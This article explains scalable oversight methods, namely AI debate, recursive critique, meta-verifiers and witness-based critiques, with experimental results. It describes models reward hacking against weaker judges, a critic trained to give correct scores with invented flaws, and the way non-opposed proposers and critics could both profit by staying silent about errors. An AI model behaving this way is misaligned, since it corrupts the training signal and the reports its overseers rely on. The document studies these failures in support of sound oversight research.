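# Oversight protocols that combine AI debate with recursive critique

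## What are debate and recursive critique, and why combine them?

Debate and recursive critique are two methods for evaluating the work of an AI model that is more capable than its evaluator. In a debate, two models argue against each other before a judge, who picks the winner. In recursive critique, models criticise an answer, then criticise the criticisms, and so on, until the judge has something simple enough to settle. Both belong to scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research on how to supervise systems whose output people cannot easily check. Some newer designs use elements of both.

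The problem arises mainly in training. Developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. A program can score a calculation with a known result, but someone has to read a legal contract to score it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that every passage of a contract matters, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, yet paying experts to read a whole contract for each training example would be prohibitively expensive. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, observe that people may also be unable to tell whether the behaviour of a system with superhuman ability is desirable, or even whether the system's own justification holds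 up.

When the judge misses a model's errors, the model is rewarded for them, so training teaches it to make more. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gains reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports this on mathematics problems with a judge weaker than the model in training. The scores the judge gave kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

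Critiques can help even a weaker judge, because confirming a flaw usually takes less skill than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had model-written critiques.

### The players and the games

The proposer, a model, gives an answer and defends it. The critic, also a model, looks for flaws in that answer. The judge, a human or a weaker model, reads what they write and gives a verdict, which determines the reward during training. Theoretical papers tend to call the proposer Alice and the critic Bob.

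In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and no critic opposes it. Experimenters use it as a baseline, since any benefit from adding an opponent should show up as a gain over consultancy. Some earlier experiments made the consultant defend an assigned answer, sometimes one it would not have endorsed, which made the baseline artificially weak. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore let the consultant argue for its own answer in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

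Debate adds an opponent and makes one side's gain the other's loss. Under the original rules in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the winner. After training, the model can answer without a debate. The scheme depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

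In many later experiments, only the proposer gives an answer, and the critic responds to it. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, if the proposer's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r. Elasky and colleagues use a less adversarial setup in which the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) define recursive critique level by level, with no fixed number of players. A first-order critique compares two answers to a question, a second-order critique compares two first-order critiques, and so on. They hypothesize that each level is easier to judge than the one below. For example, a reader who can't assess a long proof may still be able to assess a review of it, because the review has already picked out the steps that matter. The idea is related to recursive reward modeling,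 which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed. In that approach, people train assistants on simpler, narrower tasks, then use those assistants to evaluate an agent working on a harder one.

### A worked example: eight numbers

Take the list 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 4, 7, 6. The numbers add up to 43, but the proposer claims 45. Suppose the judge can add two numbers reliably and look up any one entry, but has no time to look up all eight.

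The proposer has to support its total with two half-sums, one for the first four numbers and one for the last four. The half-sums must add up to 45, or the judge will notice, so at least one of them must be false. Suppose the proposer gives 17, which is correct, and 28, which should be 26. The critic disputes the 28. The proposer then splits that claim into 13 for the 9 and the 4, which is correct, and 15 for the 7 and the 6, which is false. The critic disputes the 15. The proposer splits a third time, claiming that the seventh number is 7 and the eighth is 8. The critic disputes the eighth, the judge looks it up and finds a 6, and the proposer loses.

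At every split, the proposer had to put its surplus of 2 somewhere, and the critic disputed the half that contained it. An honest proposer is safe under the same procedure because, whichever halves the critic disputes, the procedure ends at a number that really is in the list. This saves the judge little work with eight numbers, but with 1,048,576 numbers, twenty splits are enough and the judge still looks up only one entry.

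Splitting a claim this way is called decomposition, and the smaller claims are called subclaims. Irving and colleagues used the same halving method on a harder question, the exact number of primes below a very large number. In their version, the judge does a little addition and subtraction at each step and, at the end, checks whether one number is prime.

Arguments in ordinary language can narrow in the same way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) imagine a proposer that submits a large change to a software project. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, but the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge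 now only has to find out which version is installed, without reading the rest of the code.

### One path or the whole tree

Suppose an answer draws three objections, each objection draws three counter-objections, and this continues to a depth of four. A complete recursive critique then has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes. A debate over the same material follows one path from the answer to the bottom, which is five nodes. With ten objections per node, the complete critique has 11,111 nodes, while the debate still has five.

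Recursive critique can explore only part of the tree of possible critiques. Wen and colleagues keep only two items at each level, so a third-order critique takes about as much work as seven answers. But this limit leaves out most possible objections, and whoever gives the final verdict works from everything the lower levels produced.

*AI safety via debate*, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, introduces debate by starting from recursive critique. A person may not see the flaws in an answer. A model can point them out, but its criticisms may also be flawed, and so on. The paper describes debate as the natural limit of this series. A single path can stand in for the whole tree of criticisms and replies because a strong opponent will have steered it towards the weakest point. For this to work, the paper explains, the judge has to let a debater win by refuting just one of the opponent's points,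 however many others are left standing. Competitive debaters would find this rule odd, but a judge who is still impressed by the unrefuted points will get the wrong result.

Whether the path leads to a flaw therefore depends on how well the opponent chooses it. In the eight-number debate, the critic had to know which half was false at each split. A critic that guessed might find the false entry only one time in eight, and about one time in a million on the list of 1,048,576 numbers. A worse possibility is an obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can locate the flaw even if both know there is one.

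### What debate guarantees, and on what assumptions

Theorists want a protocol to guarantee completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest proposer with a correct answer can win, whatever the critic does. Soundness means that a critic can beat a proposer with a wrong answer, whatever the proposer does. When the protocol involves chance, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras require the judge to accept a correct claim with probability at least c and a false one with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between the two probabilities.

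The eight-number debate has c = 1 and s = 0 if the critic can add. If the critic can only guess, the debate is still complete, since no path leads to a false entry when the proposer is honest. But it is no longer sound, because a lying proposer can win up to seven times in eight.

Irving and colleagues used computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to work out how hard a question a judge can settle with this sort of help. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n (such as n², but not 2ⁿ).

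NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution, even if finding one is very hard. One example is whether a school can make a timetable without clashes. With a proposer and no critic, a judge can only decide problems in NP, by checking the solution x that the proposer shows it. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, as well as questions such as whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Showing the winning first move does not prove that the player can force a win, because a proof has to deal with every possible reply.

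The critic supplies the replies. With one move each, the proposer wins on question q if it can find a statement x such that the judge still accepts after every possible response y. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for all". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this shape can express every problem in PSPACE. This gives the 2018 theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in the debate gives the right answer.

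The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge, though limited, never errs. The prime-counting debate shows how heavily the theorem relies on the first assumption. For numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, the debate ends after 1,000 halvings, which puts little burden on the judge. But the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps to produce the honest proposer's opening claim. They call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Much of the later theoretical work aims to keep the two guarantees while limiting the honest side's computation to what a real model could manage.

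*AI safety via debate* compares debate with amplification, in which a person splits a question into subquestions, a model answers them by the same method, and the person combines the answers. In theory, the two methods can solve the same problems, because recursion of polynomial depth, like debate, can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. In practice, their structures differ. If the judge can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate about the best one takes two moves: the proposer names a place, and the critic names a better one if there is one. Amplification needs a tree whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of places.

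### Why combine them, and how to count the cost

Debate reduces the judge's work, but the verdict depends on where the critic chooses to look. Recursive critique can look in more places, but this takes more work, and a critic rewarded for reporting flaws may report flaws that do not exist, which a weak judge may believe. Possible remedies are to have another model check the critique, let the proposer reply to it, or penalize the critic when it is wrong. Each of these makes recursive critique more like debate. Meanwhile, work on debate has moved towards recursive critique by dividing arguments up so that a critic need not know beforehand which part is false.

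Comparing such designs requires a measure of the judge's effort, and the literature has several. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the smallest number of bits that the judge must read to decide correctly. The 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate counts the questions put to human judgment, and aims to keep that number the same however long the contract is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) also counts how many times the debate must be run before the critic is nearly certain to have caught a lie. A design can do well on one measure and poorly on another. If the critic in the eight-number debate guesses, for example, the judge still reads a few short claims and looks up one entry per debate, but may need about eight debates on average before the lie is caught.

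The main designs are these:

- In verified critique, one model looks for flaws and another checks whether they are real, as in the proof-writing system that *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes.
- In critique with rebuttal, the proposer replies to the critic before the judge decides.
- In trained debate, Kenton and colleagues train proposer and critic against each other, with a weaker judge's verdicts as the reward.
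- In cross-examination, as *Debate is efficient with your time* uses the term, one debater writes out an entire computation and the other points to a single step as wrong.
- In market making, from Hubinger's *AI safety via market making*, one model predicts what a person will conclude in the end, and a second model tries to shift that conclusion as far as it can.
- In prover-estimator debate, the proposer splits its claim into subclaims, the critic gives each a probability, and the proposer chooses which probability to contest.
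- In the October 2026 successor by Li and colleagues, the critic either shows that the proposer's argument is too sensitive to small errors or draws a subclaim at random, with carefully chosen odds, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

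## Does it help to have critiques checked by further critiques?

Recursive critique helps a weak judge only if each level is easier to judge than the one below. Wen and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether this condition holds, one with people at every level, one with people judging the work of models, and one with models alone.

In their version, every critic reads everything below it and gives its own answer to the original question, with reasons. It does not have to side with either of the two items it compares, and it can give a new answer if everything below looks wrong.

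A higher-level critic might do better simply because more work has already gone into the question. To allow for this, Wen and colleagues compared each level with a majority vote that took the same effort. A second-order critique builds on two answers and two first-order critiques, so it takes five pieces of work in total. The same effort could instead produce two answers and three first-order critiques, and the three critics could then vote.

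### People judging people

In the first experiment, 32 annotators with bachelor's degrees worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice exam questions, with up to 20 minutes per question at each level. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the minutes one person spent on a question.

| Task | Answer | First-order critique | Second-order critique | Vote among first-order critiques, equal effort | Minutes, answer → second-order critique |
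|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 18.4 → 15.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 | 14.6 → 15.5 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 17.8 → 10.3 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 | 16.7 → 15.0 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 | 16.3 → 12.6 |

Accuracy rose at both steps in every task, and in four of the five tasks the second-order critic needed less time than someone answering from scratch. However, second-order critique was only 0 to 4 points more accurate than the equal-effort vote. One question is worth 1.6 points, so even the largest lead, in mathematics, is fewer than three questions out of 64. Most of the improvement came from the first round of critique.

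Wen and colleagues added a third level of critique for two of the tasks. In English, it reached 67.2%, compared with 63.0% for an equal-effort vote among second-order critiques. In mathematics, it reached 93.8%, compared with about 91% for the vote. These leads also amount to only two or three questions.

The times in the table are for one person at one level. A second-order critique of a mathematics question took about 74 minutes in total, counting everyone's work. The method can therefore save human labour only if machines do the lower levels.

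### People judging models

The second experiment tried this with two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 (7 billion and 72 billion parameters). The models answered questions too hard for most of the annotators, then criticised their own answers and their own critiques. The annotators did only the top level. In the table, the figure in brackets is the accuracy of the model's work one level below, which the annotators had to improve on.

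| Setting | Person alone | First-order critique | Second-order critique | Third-order critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B model | 43.8 | 53.1 (46.1) | 56.3 (47.7) | 54.7 (50.8) |
| Mathematics, 72B model | 43.8 | 68.8 (63.3) | 70.3 (61.7) | 65.6 (64.1) |
| English, 7B model | 34.4 | 59.4 (52.3) | 67.2 (61.7) | 64.1 (64.8) |
| English, 72B model | 34.4 | 67.2 (65.6) | 64.1 (65.6) | 71.9 (68.0) |

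The annotators beat the model in ten of the twelve comparisons, by up to 8.6 points. This is encouraging for scalable oversight, since people who could answer only a third of the English questions alone improved on a model that could answer more than half. But accuracy did not rise at every level in any of the four settings, and in three of them the third-order critique did worse than the second. The benchmark is also weaker than in the first experiment, because the annotators had to beat the model's average accuracy, not an equal-effort vote. Part of their lead may therefore come from seeing two attempts at each question.

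### Models judging models

When models were used at every level, most of the benefit disappeared. Across five benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and reading, critiques of any order did not reliably improve on the models' first answers.

The results look better on harder questions, which a model got right in some attempts but fewer than 70%. On competition mathematics, the score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose steadily from 31.7% to 35.9% over three levels of critique. The gains were less steady for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Its score rose from 24.7% to 40.0% after the first critique, fell to 34.7% after the second, and recovered only to 37.3% after the third.

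Wen and colleagues also sorted the critiques by how many of the critic's two inputs were correct. Given one correct and one incorrect input, the two models chose correctly between 42% and 56% of the time at every level. Given two incorrect inputs, Qwen found the right answer in less than 2% of cases. Gemma did so in 13.6% of cases at the first level, 4.8% at the second and 2.7% at the third. The models rarely rejected a mistake that both inputs shared, and for Gemma the extra levels made this worse.

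These are small models by current standards, and nobody had trained them specifically to criticise critiques. Wen and colleagues suggest such training as the next step.

### Training a critic not to invent flaws

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a critic of this kind for mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* explains that the company did this because an earlier version of its training had a loophole.

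In that version, experts gave each sample proof a score s of 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a critic, which it calls a verifier, to list a proof's flaws and predict the score. If the verifier predicted s′, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, provided it used the required format.

This reward depended only on the score. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it leaves out a case. A verifier that misses this gap, reports a division by zero that never happens, and gives the proof 0 still earns the full reward. This training can therefore produce a critic that gives correct scores but made-up reasons for them, which is a serious defect if a judge, or the model that wrote the proof, has to act on those reasons.

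DeepSeek closed the loophole in three steps:

1. Experts graded the verifier's written analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1. They asked whether the reported flaws existed and whether those flaws justified the score.
2. DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades.
3. It went on training the verifier, but now multiplied the old reward by the meta-verifier's grade.

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score cannot make up for invented flaws. In the example, if the meta-verifier gives the analysis 0, the whole reward is 0.

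Training the verifier with a second critic, the meta-verifier, raised the average grade of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the meta-verifier assigned these grades, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it. Grades from experts who had no part in the training would be stronger evidence.

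The meta-verifier checks only the flaws that the verifier reports. To catch flaws that a single run of the verifier might miss, DeepSeek runs it many times on each new proof when labelling automatically. The meta-verifier then checks each analysis that reports a problem several times, and the analysis counts if most of these checks confirm it. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no run finds a genuine problem, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and DeepSeek reports that the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgment.

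The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a mark for the self-assessment, which again depends on both the predicted score and the meta-verifier's grade. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model admits that it is worthless and gives sound reasons, but nothing if the model presents it as correct. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, but this result does not show how much meta-verification contributed.

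Other work suggests that models often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 proofs written by models, then asked eleven models to judge the same proofs and explain their verdicts. The models' average success rate at rejecting invalid proofs fell by 12.3 percentage points when their reasons also had to match the experts'. For GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, it fell from 73% to 55%.

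The same study shows how much the difficulty of checking a critique depends on the information available to the checker. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time when it graded the explanations with access to the experts' annotations. When it checked proofs without any annotations, it rejected only 32% of the invalid ones for sound reasons. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has a harder task than the grader in this study because it has no expert annotation of the proof to consult.

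Even so, a second look at reported flaws seems to help. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) split each proof into small self-contained blocks, have a model check every block, and then have a model grade the reported errors again. Without the second grading, the system had a worse trade-off between catching real errors and raising false alarms.

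### One more critique, or more votes?

A developer with spare computing power can add a critique of the critique or collect more first-order critiques. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *ScalePRM* as ways of producing training data for a process reward model, which marks each step of a solution as right or wrong.

One model used two methods to check eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. In the first, it checked a solution, criticised its own check, and merged the two. In the second, it checked the solution 16 times independently and took a majority vote on each step. Rahman and colleagues then trained a reward model on each method's labels and tested whether it could find the first wrong step in 3,400 other solutions. They report F1, here the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions.

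| Training labels from | Reward model giving verdicts only | Reward model giving reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| A single check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| A check plus a critique of it | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 checks, vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| The same vote, plus a critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| 16 checks, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

The critique helped when there was only one check to improve. Voting helped more. When labels had already gone through a vote on the final verdict, adding a critique raised one score slightly and lowered the other. The comparison gives voting an advantage, because 16 checks take far more work than one check, a critique and a merger. The result still agrees with the human results of Wen and colleagues, where voting with equal effort gave much of the second level's benefit.

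Voting can also fail as a training signal. When Rahman and colleagues used agreement among a model's own answers directly as its reward, training went well for about 150 steps, then collapsed as the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Critiques that carry a witness

Another approach is to accept a critique only if it comes with evidence that a limited judge can check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls such evidence a witness. It might be a counterexample to a lemma, a test that a program fails, or an algebraic slip in a particular line. The judge works within a fixed limit on effort, reads only the relevant part of the answer, and can uphold the critique, reject it, or leave it unresolved.

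Marro and colleagues use this design to rank models when nobody has an answer key:

1. A model writes a question and answers it. The question goes forward only if no other model can show that it is badly posed or that its author's answer is wrong.
2. A second model, the proposer, answers the question.
3. The question's author now acts as critic. It either accepts the answer or submits a claim of error with a witness.
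4. The two can argue about the claim for up to five turns each, and either may concede.
5. The remaining models vote on the claim. If they are not unanimous, a person decides.

The critic can also object that an answer is too obscure to check by pointing to a missing step or an undefined symbol. If the judge agrees, the proposer loses, so they cannot protect a weak argument by making it hard to follow. But a correct answer can also lose because it is poorly explained.

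If the judge never upholds a false claim of error, a correct and clearly written answer survives, which gives a form of completeness. Soundness is weaker, because a wrong answer loses only if a short witness to the error exists and one of the available critics finds it. A stronger critic might still refute an answer that survives these critics.

Eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions in the main experiment. The critic disputed an answer in about 620 cases. The panel of models unanimously upheld 566 of these claims, rejected 10, and passed 44 to human judges. The judges therefore settled only about 7% of the disputes, and for each one they read a single claim instead of checking a whole solution.

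There is only limited evidence that weak models make good judges. Measured against a much stronger model, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly but gave the right verdict on 95% of critiques. However, the panel found about nine in ten claims valid, so a judge that upheld every claim would have done almost as well. A test with many more false critiques would show whether weak judges can distinguish them from valid ones.

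Marro and colleagues estimated how many wrong answers had survived by looking for surviving answers to the same question that contradicted each other, since at least one of the two must be wrong. They found contradictions in 4.2% of 3,779 pairs. The rate was 14–18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs among the four strongest models. But this test cannot detect an error that both models share.

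### What is missing without an opponent

No matter how many levels of critique there are, nobody checks the last critic, so the process ends with whatever that critic believes. A debate instead ends at a point the judge can settle directly.

Adding more critics does not help much if they share a blind spot. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If the first accepts a share a of all false claims, the second a share b, and their errors have correlation r, the share that both accept is

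ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. If the more accurate model errs only where the other does, both accept 5%, so the less accurate model catches none of the other's errors.

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing critics from different model families achieved little. In one test of 15 open models, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second measuring method, the share rose slightly. The correlation affects only the second term of the formula, and each model's own error rate matters at least as much. These figures come from probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, so they may not carry over exactly to written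 critiques.

Studies of written verdicts disagree about whether it helps to use models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer, whereas *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one. In a small test, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 documents and programs with 150 planted errors. Pairing a review by the model that wrote the material with one by a different model caught 57% of the errors, against 43% for two reviews by the original model. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Any benefit from using different models may also shrink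 over time, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Some systems guard against false agreement by not letting approvals outvote an objection. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system for research mathematics in which one concrete fatal defect is enough to reject a proof, however many reviewers have approved it. This works as long as at least one reviewer sees the defect.

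The other loss concerns incentives, because the 2018 theorem about debate depends on one side's gain being the other's loss. If the proposer and critic are both rewarded whenever the final reviewer is satisfied, a false answer with an approving critique benefits them both, and neither gains by pointing out the error. If their rewards are opposed, the critic can win by showing the judge the flaw in a false answer, so silence is no longer a stable outcome.

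Neither recursive self-critiquing nor meta-verification has this property. Wen and colleagues state that their method is not zero-sum. DeepSeek's verifier is rewarded for agreeing with expert scores and with a meta-verifier trained on expert grades. Its reliability therefore depends on whether the meta-verifier generalizes from proofs that experts can grade to proofs that they can't.

In principle, the witness design restores opposition between the critic and the proposer. If a claim is upheld, the critic wins and the proposer loses; if it is rejected, the reverse happens. The proposer can also defend itself before the vote. But Marro and colleagues used the wins and losses only to rank existing models, not to train them, so their results do not show how models would behave if they were trained to win. Kenton and colleagues do train on fully opposed rewards, while the rewards in Elasky and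 colleagues' debates are only partly opposed, since both sides can win.

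## Does a rebuttal after the critique help a weaker judge?

A rebuttal lets the proposer expose a mistaken critique, but a persuasive rebuttal can also lead the judge to dismiss a sound objection. The experiments in this section mostly use models that follow instructions for the game but have not been trained to play it.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave human judges a few minutes with a story. The judges answered about 75% of questions correctly without any arguments and 72% after reading arguments for two rival answers and a counter-argument to each, which is not a significant difference. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story, so judges saw only the passages the debaters quoted. With skilled human debaters, judges were right 84% of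 the time, against 74% in consultancy, but with GPT-4 arguing there was no difference. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate did help when models argued over a hidden story. Model judges reached 76% and human judges 88%, against 54% and 78% in consultancy, and more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. Some of this benefit may come from debaters supplying evidence that the judge lacked. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) hid nothing from the judge in six of their nine tasks. On those tasks, debate still beat consultancy, but it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone, and the number of turns hardly mattered. Elasky and colleagues also show the judge the whole problem,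 and they drop the assigned answers that made consultancy a weak baseline in these studies.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues use this procedure:

1. The proposer solves a problem and writes out its answer.
2. The critic reads the answer and says whether it agrees, with reasons.
3. Each side makes two speeches. They write at the same time, so each sees only the other's earlier speeches, and neither may change its position.
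4. The judge reads the problem, the answer and the exchange, then decides whether the answer is correct.

If the critic is free to agree with the proposer, the judge can treat its choice to object or agree as evidence, which isn't possible when the rules force the critic to object to every answer. On one set of 976 programming problems, 26% of the proposer's answers were wrong. The error rate was 85% among answers the critic disputed and 9% among those it accepted.

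This freedom weakens soundness, because the critic can win by endorsing a wrong answer that the judge then accepts.

The programming problems come from CodeContests+, where hidden tests decide whether a program is correct. Elasky and colleagues also used the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. They scored how well the judge labeled answers correct or incorrect using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of answers given the label that deserve it, and recall, the share of answers deserving the label that receive it. If 75 of 100 answers are correct and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 75%, but its F1 is 86% for correct answers and 0% for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 43%.

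The table compares debate with consultancy. In each row, one model plays both proposer and critic. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone (%) | Gain in macro-F1 | Verdicts endorsing a wrong answer (%) | Judge checked for itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 / 65.2 | +14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 | 99 → 98 |
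| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 / 12.5 | +14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 88 → 91 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 / 28.8 | +15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 / 59.0 | +1.4 | 13.5 → 13.5 | 82 → 31 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 | 13.3 → 14.9 | 67 → 53 |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones. For training, this is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct answers, because endorsing a wrong answer reinforces the error, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

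The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing is probably too high. The judge was instructed to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own check, which seems to have led it to invent bugs in correct programs. With simpler instructions, the judge did much better in consultancy and about the same in debate, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points. Keeping the original instructions but using a judge as large as the critic cut the gain to 3.3 points. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

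Extra computation does not explain the benefit, at least on code. When Elasky and colleagues added a second independent consultant instead of a critic, macro-F1 rose by an insignificant 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 for the smaller one.

### What the critic and the judge each have to do

Models are often better at checking answers than at producing them. This was true of the critic in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, so it was not enough to make debate work. Debate succeeded in the three pairings where the critic classified answers clearly better than a judge that saw only the answer. In the other two, the critic had essentially no lead over that judge. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after debate was within 3 points of the critic's own, so debate brought the judge up to roughly the critic's level but not beyond it.

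The judge also has to check the critique instead of just summarising it. In one problem, a program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total. The critic pointed out that the program accepted totals too small for any tree. The Qwen3.5-35B judge worked through a new case with three nodes, found that the smallest possible total was 5, and saw that the program would accept 3. It rejected the program, which it had approved without a critique.

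The gpt-oss-20B judge handled a similar objection badly. The critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for 0, and approved it with 99% confidence. As the table shows, this judge checked far less on its own once a critic was present.

Claude Opus estimated these checking rates from samples of transcripts, and no human has verified its labels. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the data cannot show whether a good critic would help a judge that does not check. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's lead on a small set of answers with known labels before using debate to assign rewards.

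A faulty answer key can make debate look worse than it is. When members of the same team ran earlier experiments on the BigCodeBench benchmark, judges appeared to endorse 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The team traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. An automated review later flagged problems in 57% of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks, including a test that required several files with the same name, which no file system allows.

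### Taking the rebuttals away

Elasky and colleagues tested how much the later speeches contributed by showing the judge only the answer and the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, macro-F1 did not change measurably, and 94% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same. On the 976 programming problems, the later speeches changed 36 of the larger Qwen pairing's verdicts and raised its error rate by 0.8 percentage points.

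The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, was easier to sway. The speeches changed 132 of its 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejection to approval. Its overall error rate barely changed, but its verdicts became a worse training signal because it endorsed more wrong answers (14.9% of all verdicts, up from 11.1%), even though it rejected fewer correct ones (7.5%, down from 11.4%).

Leaving out the speeches also saves about half the text. A full debate between the larger Qwen models used about 60,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, not counting the original answer. A single critique and verdict used about 31,000, and consultancy used 38,000. For the Gemini pairing, the cost per puzzle fell from $0.49 to $0.13. So for labelling answers one at a time, the evidence favours an answer, one critique and a verdict.

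However, the experiment removed both sides' speeches together, so it did not isolate the effect of the proposer's reply.

### When a reply should matter

A reply can help a correct answer only if the critic has wrongly objected to it. This happened to 0.8–1.7% of the puzzle answers and 3.5% of the larger Qwen model's programs, so replies had little to correct in the three successful pairings. False objections were more common in the weakest pairing, where they affected 10.7% of all answers and made up a third of the critic's objections. But that pairing also had a judge that often did not check what it read.

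False critiques of programs can be convincing because the critic seems to have worked through the code. In one case, the critic traced a correct program but left out a line that reduced a counter after each step, so it concluded that the program would print −1 when it actually prints 3. The proposer's reply named the line the critic had left out, but the critic repeated its trace. With the reply, a judge can discover that the critic is wrong by checking whether that line is in the program, instead of redoing the whole trace.

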